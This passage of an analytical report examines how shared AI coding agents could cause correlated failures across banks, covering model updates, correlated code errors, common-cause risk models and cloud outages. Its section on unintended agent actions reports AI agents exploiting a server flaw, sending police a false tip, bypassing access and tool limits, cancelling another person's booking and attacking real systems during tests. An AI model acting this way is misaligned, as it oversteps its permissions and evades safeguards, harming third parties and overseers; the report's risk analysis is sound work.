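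At the AI Consortium's meeting on 9 February 2026, members said that firms' limited control over such changes, which often come at short notice, could be a source of correlated risk, according to the Bank of England's minutes. The Consortium's workshop on concentration risk was also working with an AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a financial industry body, on ways to help firms see more clearly which models, data, cloud services and hardware their AI systems depend on.

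Those present included staff from large customers (JPMorgan, HSBC, Goldman Sachs and Santander) and large suppliers (Amazon Web Services and Microsoft). The members spoke for themselves, and their views are not Bank of England or FCA policy. The minutes don't describe any update that caused trouble at several firms. They are good evidence that people close to the industry take the problem seriously, but they don't show how likely it is.

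Versions of a model can differ in ways that matter to a bank. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in Claude Code in 18–25% of cases and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 40–48%. The evaluators deliberately made the test hard by writing the start of the model's output for it, so the rates don't show how often either model behaves destructively in everyday use. But the difference between them suggests that a change of version could greatly alter the number of harmful actions at every customer.

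The newer model was safer in this comparison, so a bank that refused all updates to avoid surprises would keep the more destructive one. Many suppliers allow customers to stay on a fixed version for a time, which lets them test the next one before switching. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and every customer who has waited must then switch by the same deadline. Many banks may therefore still change versions at around the same time.

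A flawed update to a coding agent reaches many firms quickly, but it usually takes longer to do damage. It does not alter code that is already live, so it can affect a bank's live systems only through the changes the agent makes afterwards, and these still have to pass the release checks. In the first days, a bank would probably see more failed tests, more rejected changes or unusual costs. Each of these has many possible causes, so the bank might blame its own developers or a difficult project. A supervisor or supplier that could compare several banks would find the pattern sooner.

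If the supplier still offers the old version, the bank can switch back in minutes. It then has to find and check the code it released while using the new version, which is much easier if it recorded the model version with every change.

### Agents take the same unintended action

Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for, often because something stands in the way of their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had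 minimal real-world impact.

In one incident, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following a very loose instruction to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model needed no special access because the form was open to the public.

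The report shows that an agent can act in these ways, but a supervisor cannot use it to estimate how often this would happen at banks. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs with a problem.

For many firms to be at risk together, the same model must also tend to make the same choice each time. Some tests suggest that it can. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Aikido, which ran the model in a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw. The model got around a gym's seven-day limit on advance bookings in 9 of 10 runs, but it took the more harmful step of cancelling another member's booking in only two.

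Results from security testing are less clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that, in separate tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four runs. These models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. A bank's agent would normally have those safeguards and no instruction to attack.

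Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models broke into real systems, including an attack on a company's website. Each involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, the same flaw could affect many banks without any coordination between their agents, if those agents met the same obstacle and responded to it in the same way.

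The four cases also support AI Consortium members' warning in February that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures within and between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ". Anthropic's incidents involved four different models, but the same outside partner had built all the tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and this partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Banks that hired the same contractor to set up their agents could run a similar risk, even if each chose a different model.

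*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in normal use, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If that limit held at a bank whose agents produced a million outputs a day, there could be up to 100 attempts daily. Most would probably be harmless, and they would occur in unrelated tasks at different times. They would coincide across banks only if something gave many agents the same problem at once. For example, if a popular package registry started to require a new login, agents at several banks would lose access in the middle of their work, and some might look for another credential on the developer's machine.

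Such actions may come to light late. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that nobody told Philadelphia's police about the false tip for months. Anthropic also missed one of its four security incidents, which dated from January, when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It found that incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A bank has far fewer transcripts to search, but it needs complete logs and a reason to look. It sees only its own logs, so it cannot tell whether other banks have the same problem.

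Withholding credentials for live systems is still the most dependable barrier. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that these tools blocked every case in the October report, but this tested them only against known behaviour, and the next workaround may be different.

A bank can also switch the agents off, but that won't undo what they have already done to someone else's system. Some Consortium members also worried that an emergency shutdown could disrupt critical functions, for example by impeding payments across the financial system. This is a smaller concern for an agent that only edits code on a developer's machine. But if the agent runs inside the pipeline that releases software, stopping it halfway through a release could leave some servers with the new version and others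 with the old one.

### How the paths compare

The table compares how each path would affect a typical bank. The last column covers publicly known cases as of early December 2026.

| Path | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service lost or withdrawn | Minutes for an outage, weeks or months for a change in price or terms | Obvious to every user | High: work resumes when access returns or staff switch tools | Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan in Hong Kong, 2026 |
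| Tampered update or package | Hours to days | Low until someone inspects the software | High for the software, low for deleted data and stolen credentials | Amazon Q in 2025 and several packages in 2026, with no known damage at a bank |
| Same weakness in many firms' code | Months to build up, then possibly minutes once something triggers it | Very low before the trigger | Slow: each firm must repair its own code | No known case at several banks |
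| Model update | Hours to days to reach users, longer to affect live systems | Moderate, but easy to mistake for a local problem | High if the old version is available, though released code remains | Updates are routine, but no known case of joint failure at banks |
| Same unintended action | Minutes at one firm, and across firms only if they share a trigger | Depends on logs and monitoring | Often low, especially for other people's systems | Tests and Anthropic's internal use, with no known case at several banks |

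Loss of access is the only path with a clearly documented case at more than one financial firm, and in that case the banks withdrew the tool themselves. Tampered updates have occurred, and the Amazon Q incident came close to causing serious harm, but no bank appears among the victims in the public accounts. Model updates certainly reach banks, but it is unknown whether one has ever made several banks' code worse at the same time.

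A joint failure from shared weaknesses or unintended actions remains hypothetical in finance. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring about unintended actions, because an agent that damaged a live system would probably leave traces in the logs and cause complaints. It is much less reassuring about shared weaknesses, because banks could have the same flaw in their payment code today and see nothing unusual until the network slows down.

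## Estimating whether the errors would coincide

Nobody has yet reported the same agent-written flaw at several banks, so a supervisor can't use past cases to estimate how likely that is. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which several people or agents separately write the same program and researchers check whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

### Programs that people wrote separately

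The first of these experiments concerned N-version programming, a method unrelated to AI that engineers proposed in 1978 to make critical software safer. Separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which is roughly equivalent to a bank's release checks. The researchers then ran all 27 on the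 same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. To find out how many such cases chance would produce, the researchers took each program's own failure rate and calculated the probability that no program fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does. The remainder is the probability of a joint failure:

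P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was about ten times that. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so students made the same mistakes without sharing a teacher.

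The usual explanation, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of inputs, and each fails on 1% of the other 10%. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.1%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But the same inputs are hard for both programs. Even if they fail independently within that hard 10%, both fail on one in 10,000 of those inputs, which is one in 100,000 overall and ten times the prediction. In a bank, the hard inputs might be leap days or payments that time out halfway.

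Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original paper acknowledges that the experiment covered one small application, written mostly by programmers with less than a year's work experience, and that the researchers did not know whether other programs would behave the same way. The experiment still matters for judging coding agents because it suggests that errors in different banks' software were never fully independent, even when people wrote all of it.

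### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model tried to write the program once in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. The 200 entry tests were passed by 48 of the programs. Most of the other 21 attempts produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

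Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million test inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. The observed count is 3.7 times the prediction and 29 standard deviations above it, so chance can't explain the difference.

One very poor program distorts that ratio, which looks much better than the tenfold excess of 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often have failed alongside others by chance, which raises the predicted number of joint failures. The 17 programs written in Rust give a clearer picture. If they had failed independently, there would have been about 5 joint failures, but there were 419.

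Using a different agent helped only a little. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

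Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is partly reassuring, because each bank writes its own requests, so an unclear sentence in one bank's request won't appear in another's. But banks also build software from the same outside documents, such as card-scheme rules, payment-message standards and regulators' reporting templates. If one of those is ambiguous, every bank's agent has to interpret the same unclear text.

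The experiment used only one specification, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote the program only once. It therefore can't show how often an agent repeats its own mistake when fifty customers ask for the same thing.

### Same model, different instructions

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to addressing that question. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then checked whether pairs of the remaining faulty programs failed the same tests more often than they would by chance.

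On average, errors coincided in about 66% of pairs, and in 72% for edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Errors coincided more often when both programs came from the same model than when they came from different models, and this gap was about twice as wide on edge cases. This is a problem for banks because ordinary tests catch ordinary failures, so the flaws that reach live systems are more likely to involve rare inputs.

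Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, but this doesn't show that banks' differing instructions offer no protection. The three styles were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution, and none of them changed what the program had to do or the code around it. A bank's agent first reads the existing codebase. If one bank already has a well-tested function for retrying payments, its agent may reuse that function, while an agent at a bank without one writes something new and leaves out the reference number. Such local differences could make banks' errors differ far more than a change of prompt style does.

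Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independent errors, since their specifications are precise and real specifications are messy. This holds for two teams building the same thing, but is less convincing for two banks building different things in different codebases. The study's models were also smaller or older than those large banks now use, so its percentages shouldn't be carried over to Claude Code or Codex.

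### Whether a different model helps

Two banks could also use different models. Ghanem points out that organisations with independent staff, management and finances can still have the same blind spots because they license the same model. It is harder to estimate how much using different models would help, since developers train them on much of the same public code and text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a legal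 question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The multiple-choice format may create some of the apparent pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions 24 models got wrong together. After overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When the order of the options changed, the pattern followed the letter. Correcting for this left only a marginal effect. The result doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, who instead measured whether two models choose the same wrong option, but letter preferences have no equivalent in payment software.

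The findings on contest problems also conflict with those from the multiple-choice study. In code, stronger models' failures looked less like those of other models, apparently because strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones share. The result on code deserves more weight for judging banks' software, since a program can be wrong in thousands of ways and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Even so, programs from different models failed together more often than chance predicts.

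Lower correlation may also bring a smaller benefit than it seems to promise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

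The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgements.

The formula also shows that accuracy matters. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.36, they are wrong together 4.2% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. A bank that switches to a less accurate model just to differ from other banks could easily increase how often they are wrong together.

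### What happens in real projects

Experiments can't show what survives once people edit an agent's code and put it to use. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for signs of shared habits in 61,565 public submissions to Kaggle, a website that runs data-science contests. One sign was the choice of random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a program's results. By May 2026, 92% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that was popular with programmers long before AI.

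As AI assistance spread, the submissions also grew more alike in their variable names, data loading and plotting. But Burtch found no evidence that contestants' overall approaches were converging. This is probably because people tell the assistant which method to use and leave the small choices to it.

This finding is more reassuring about originality than about failures. Banks with different payment systems could still leave the same small choices to the same model, such as how long to wait for a reply, how to round an amount or whether to give a repeated request the same reference number. Contestants also have a reason to be different because they want to win, while a developer upgrading a library has no such reason. Burtch suggests that approaches may converge more in routine production work.

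Contests with more uniform code also had larger collective drops in score when the organisers switched from public test data to hidden data. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but it is only a correlation, and the contests may have differed in other ways.

The evidence on security flaws is harder to interpret. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to label AI-written code in 1,000 popular GitHub projects and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. In its analysis over time, AI accounted for a larger share of fixes than of new vulnerabilities, by 3 to 5 percentage points in 2022. In its breakdown by programming language, AI's share of new vulnerabilities exceeded its share of fixes in every language, by 0.4 points in Rust and 7.6 points in C#. These results conflict, and the detector was right only about 72% of the time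 on a test set split evenly between human and AI code. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that AI makes software safer overall and that it makes software less safe.

Wang and colleagues report near-identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suspect that shared models are the source. Some of it may instead come from people who copied the same example from a website, because the detector can't reliably distinguish copied code from AI-generated code. Most of the weaknesses the study associates with AI involve careless handling of input or risky standard functions, and few involve access rules. Input handling is much the same at every bank, so differences between codebases would probably give less protection against these flaws than against errors in a bank's own business rules.

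### A model of joint failure

None of these studies gives the probability that several banks fail together. A simple common-cause model at least shows how that probability depends on the amount of sharing. Suppose each firm has a serious software failure in a given year with probability p. A share β (beta) of that probability comes from a single shock that hits every firm, and the rest comes from the firm's own independent problems. The shock then occurs with probability βp, and:

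P(five or more fail) ≈ βp + P(five or more fail independently)

For 20 firms with p = 1%, the expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year whatever the value of β, so a supervisor who looked only at this average would not see the effect of β. If β is zero, the chance that five or more firms fail in the same year is about 1.4 in a million. If β is 0.2, the shock, which makes all 20 firms fail, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. This raises the chance of five or more failures to about 2 in a thousand, roughly 1,500 times as high.

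| Share of failures from the shock (β) | Chance of five or more failures if p = 1% | Chance of five or more failures if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 in a million | 0.05 in a million |
| 0.01 | 100 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 0.05 | 500 in a million | 250 in a million |
| 0.2 | 2,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

The contrast would be even greater if the comparison counted only failures on the same day, because the independent firms' five failures could be spread over the whole year, while the shock hits every firm at once.

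Assuming that the shock hits every firm is less realistic, because some firms will use another product, install the update later or catch the flaw in their release checks. If the shock hits each firm with a probability of one half, it has to occur twice as often to account for the same share of failures. The chance of five or more failures then rises to about 4 in a thousand, but about ten firms fail in a typical shock instead of 20. Partial protection therefore makes the worst case smaller but does not necessarily make joint failures rarer.

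The model fits an outage or a tampered update fairly well, because one event reaches many firms. It fits a weakness in many firms' code only if something triggers the weakness everywhere at about the same time, as the slow payment network did in the earlier example.

### Whether a better tool makes up for it

The best argument for a shared agent is that a good one makes every firm safer, and some of the evidence supports it. In the replication of the 1986 experiment, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests ever failed. In the contest study, no combination of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 91%. These results come from tests in which the versions vote, which banks don't do, but they show how much mixing in weaker tools can reduce reliability.

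Suppose the shared agent halves every firm's chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%, and β is still 0.2. The expected number of failures falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, which is a real gain for the firms and their customers. But the chance of five or more failures is still about 1 in 1,000, roughly 700 times the chance for independent firms that each have a 1% chance of failure.

Fully independent firms are an unfair comparison, though. Banks already share software libraries, cloud providers and textbooks, and human programmers make the same mistakes. It is fairer to compare the probability of a shock before and after the firms adopt the agent. Joint failures become rarer only if:

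β(after) × p(after) < β(before) × p(before)

If shared causes accounted for 5% of failures before firms adopted the agent, and the agent halves the failure rate, joint failures become rarer as long as the shared-cause fraction β stays below 10%. If β were 20%, joint failures would be twice as common as before.

A better tool may also change β. If it removes only the random mistakes, p could fall from 1% to 0.5% while the shared shock stays just as likely. β would then double from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of five or more failures would remain at 2 in a thousand. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off faults more easily than common ones. But if the tool is especially good at the hard cases that everyone used to get wrong, β could fall along with p, and the shared agent would be safer on both counts.

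The agent may be worth having even if joint failures do become more common. If one firm's failure does 1 unit of damage, the expected damage for 20 independent firms with p = 1% is 0.2 units a year. With the shared agent, p = 0.5% and β = 0.2, and the ordinary expected damage is 0.1 units. The supervisor must then add the extra damage from all 20 firms failing together, multiplied by its probability of 1 in 1,000. The two arrangements break even if that extra damage is 100 units, on top of the ordinary 20. The shared agent is therefore better as long as 20 simultaneous failures do less than about six times as much damage as 20 separate ones.

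If an internal reporting tool fails at many firms at once, the harm is probably little more than if the failures happened separately, so the option with fewer failures overall should be better. When one bank's payments are down, customers can often use another bank, but not when most banks are down together, so the harm could grow much faster than the number of firms affected.

### Why β is still unknown

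Nobody has measured β for banks that use coding agents, and the 0.2 in these examples is only an illustration. In this model, β is almost equal to the correlation between two firms' failures. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 to 0.36 in experiments, but they measured models' judgements of identical claims, so those values may not apply to banks. Banks give agents different tasks, check the results and run the code on different customers' transactions. Each of these could lower the correlation, and a shared update or a shared reviewer could raise it again.

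Waiting for real failures won't settle the question soon. With p = 1% and β = 0.2, the shock occurs about once in 500 years. Ten years without a shock would be almost certain, so observing them would reveal little about the true value of β. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about software testing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that critical systems need, or justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently at such rates.

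Part of β is easier to estimate. Several banks could give their agents the same invented payment task, each in its own codebase and with its own instructions, and run the resulting code on the same inputs. Comparing the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent would show how much local differences help prevent shared failures. Ghanem proposes a related measure for the review stage, which compares how often a reviewer misses the agent's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Neither test would show how often something triggers the same flaw at many banks at once.

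A supervisor can still reject the assumption that the firms fail independently. Even if β were only 0.01, the chance of five or more of the 20 firms failing in the same year would be about 70 times the chance under independence.

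## Judging how much damage a shared failure would do

A software fault shared by many banks could inconvenience their customers for an afternoon or hold up a country's payments for days. The damage depends on which service stops, how long it stays down, how much of the market the affected firms handle, and whether customers can get the same service elsewhere. A supervisor has to judge the damage separately from the probability of a joint failure, because a fairly likely failure may do little harm.

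### From a software fault to financial harm

A failure spreads most directly through payments, because banks use the money they receive during the day to fund the payments they send. Suppose a bank has to send £8 billion today. It starts with £3 billion in its account at the central bank and expects £5 billion from other banks. If a shared fault stops those banks from paying, this bank can send only £3 billion, even though its own software works. Other banks are then short of the £5 billion it could not send. The central bank can usually stop the shortfall from spreading by lending against collateral, provided the systems for arranging the loan still work.

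Market liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, can also fall. If several large dealers can't quote prices, investors have fewer firms to trade with and prices may swing more. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades between their members, then ask those members for more collateral. A member with plenty of money could miss the deadline for posting it because its payment system is down. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, regards clearing houses and similar infrastructure as particularly vulnerable because they are hard to replace (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

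Damage to confidence is the hardest to estimate. The ESRB argues that repeated or simultaneous disruptions, even short ones, could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money somewhere that seems safer. People can't move money out of a bank whose systems are down, so any rush to withdraw might begin only when service returns.

Wrong records can be worse than a stopped service. If a payments program sends duplicate payments for three hours, the bank can switch the program off in a minute, but then has to find every duplicate and recover money that the recipients may already have spent. For each scenario, a supervisor therefore needs estimates of both the time to restore the service and the time to correct the records.

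### How much disruption a firm may accept

UK rules require banks, insurers and other large financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption they can accept. Each firm identifies its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm or the financial system. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service, the maximum disruption it may accept. The tolerance always includes a time limit, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

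The tolerance applies to the service, regardless of which software or supplier supports it. A bank might set a 24-hour limit on disruption to card payments. It would stay within that limit if its coding agent were down for a week but cards kept working. If code written by the agent stopped card payments, the 24 hours would start immediately.

The time of day also matters. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which oversees the stability of the financial system, wants the system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. A three-hour failure in the morning leaves time to catch up, but one in the late afternoon may not. The date can matter just as much. Barclays had a serious mainframe fault on 31 January 2025, which was payday for many people and the deadline for UK tax returns. The bank later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 56% of online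 payments failed during the incident.

Each firm's tolerance for outages is a poor guide to the damage a joint failure would do. Suppose ten banks of equal size handle all of a country's bank payments, and each sets a limit of 12 hours on payment outages. If each bank fails for ten hours on a different day, nine-tenths of the country's capacity for bank payments keeps working. No bank exceeds its limit if all ten fail at once for ten hours, but nobody can make a bank payment during that time. A supervisor therefore also needs a limit for the whole system, such as the smallest share of payments that must continue at any time.

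### Two failures that many firms shared

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a new file of rules for detecting attacks. The file required 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch, and the company sent the file to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first.

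CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many customers had stayed on an older version of the program to avoid surprises, but the setting that kept them on it didn't cover the rule files. A bank that delays updates to its coding agent's client software could have the same problem, because the supplier may still change the system prompt or the underlying model for every customer on the same day.

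Staff at several international banks couldn't log in. Capitec in South Africa and Commonwealth Bank in Australia reported problems with payments, and the London Stock Exchange's news service went down while trading continued. Repairs were slow because crashed machines often couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days after the incident, although firms restored many of their most important systems much sooner. The ESRB cites estimates that the incident cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

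The financial damage could have been much greater. Many core payment and trading systems don't run on Windows, so the update couldn't crash them. Firms also knew the cause and the remedy within hours, and the fault did not alter their records.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began in a group of data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated processes were updating the internet address of a widely used database service. One applied an out-of-date plan and the other deleted that plan as obsolete, which left the address blank. Other programs could no longer find the database. AWS engineers restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because the interruption had disrupted other AWS services that relied on the database.

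Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK had trouble using their accounts, as did users of the American trading app Robinhood and the payment service Venmo. British customers may not have known that their bank relied on computers in Virginia. The damage was limited because AWS's other regions kept running, most data remained intact and AWS could make the main repair itself. The affected firms mostly had to wait and then clear their backlogs.

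### The argument over cloud concentration

Supporters of cloud computing can point to how often banks' own systems fail. Nine large UK banks and building societies told the Treasury Committee that they had suffered 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling at least 803 hours and averaging about five hours each. A failure at a single bank can also last far longer than the AWS outage. When TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts at some point, and the bank took until December to return to normal.

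Large cloud providers can afford more spare equipment and security staff than most banks can, but the failures that still occur hit many banks at once, as in Asensio and colleagues' model. A second provider can help only if the bank has already copied its data there and practised switching. The extra connections can also introduce new faults.

In a hypothetical example, ten banks running their own systems each lose 40 hours a year to outages, always at different times, for a total of 400 bank-hours. In the cloud, each loses only 15 hours, but ten of those come from an outage that hits every bank at once. The total falls to 150 bank-hours. If an hour with one bank down does 1 unit of damage, outages on the banks' own systems do 400 units a year. Cloud outages do 50 units through separate failures, plus the damage from the ten hours with every bank down. Moving to the cloud therefore reduces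 the total damage unless each of those ten hours does more than 35 units, which is 3.5 times the damage of ten separate bank-hours.

If a failure stops people from checking a balance, the harm is unlikely to grow that much, but if it stops payments, the harm easily could. The cloud debate therefore has no single answer, and neither does the debate about coding agents. A supervisor has to look at the service the code supports.

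### How far the comparison with cloud outages goes

The loss of a coding agent, unlike a cloud outage, matters mainly when the bank needs an urgent fix. Suppose a fault has stopped card payments, the bank's limit for such an outage is 24 hours, and the repair takes 8 hours with an agent or 30 by hand. If the bank loses the agent that day, it will exceed its limit.

An urgent repair would rarely coincide with an agent outage if the two were independent, but they may not be. A cloud failure could take down both the bank's app and the agent, though the bank would then mostly be waiting for the cloud provider, with little code to write. A more worrying case is a newly discovered flaw in widely used software that sends hundreds of firms to the same agent supplier on the same afternoon.

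Firms are likely to need urgent fixes more often. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Many of these discoveries make software safer, but firms have to install and test the fixes.

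Firms can also lose access to the most capable models for reasons unrelated to reliability. Project Glasswing is an Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The ESRB reported in July 2026 that the programme had effectively halted after Anthropic, citing US export controls, suspended access to the affected models for all customers. The suspension concerned restricted models, not everyday coding agents, but it shows that many firms could lose a tool for fixing software at the same time.

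If an agent wrote similar flaws into many banks' live code, they would take more work to repair than the CrowdStrike and AWS failures did. CrowdStrike's customers could all follow the same instructions, and AWS made the main repair for everyone, but each bank would have to correct its own code.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 | Coding agent outage | Similar flaw in many firms' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
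| What fails | Windows machines | Cloud services and apps that use them | Development work | Live services or their records |
| How soon firms learn the cause | Within hours | Within hours | Usually within hours | Possibly only after firms compare notes |
| Who makes the repair | Each firm, following one method | Mainly AWS | The supplier | Each firm, in its own code |
| Recovery time | Hours to ten days or more | About 15 hours | Probably hours | Possibly days or weeks |

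Fixing a flaw may take longer than exploiting it. Software vendors often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and attackers used to need more time after that to turn the published details into a working attack. The ESRB now expects advanced AI models to shorten the period before widespread, automated attacks from weeks to hours. The Bank of England reports that in one reverse-engineering test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes on a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. The Bank adds that the institute's cyber tests had no active defenders, so they don't show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank.

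Suppose attackers discover a flaw in one bank's software on Monday morning that lets them take over customer accounts. They need six hours to build a tool that works against eleven other banks with a similar flaw. Each bank needs two days to find the faulty code, one day to correct it and two days to test the correction. From Monday afternoon until Saturday morning, every bank must either leave customers exposed or switch off the affected feature. If a bank needs that feature to make payments, switching it off could exceed the bank's impact tolerance even if no attack succeeds.

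A bank could also shorten the tests. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) cautions that a flood of critical flaws may force firms to choose between staying exposed and testing corrections less, which could cause outages. A coding agent can help a bank find and correct a flaw faster, but if every bank rushes out a correction from the same model, a mistake in that correction could cause another shared failure.

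Banks have some protection against one attack that concerns the ESRB, in which attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to discover what a correction fixed. Attackers can do this with commercial software, which any customer can obtain, but they usually can't see a bank's private code. They could instead ask the same coding agent to write the same feature a hundred times, look for recurring mistakes and then test banks for them from outside. There is no known case of anyone doing this to banks.

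### What the authorities have concluded

Officials have become much more concerned about AI and financial stability, but mostly about cyberattacks or dependence on AI suppliers in general. These concerns are relevant to coding agents but are not findings about them.

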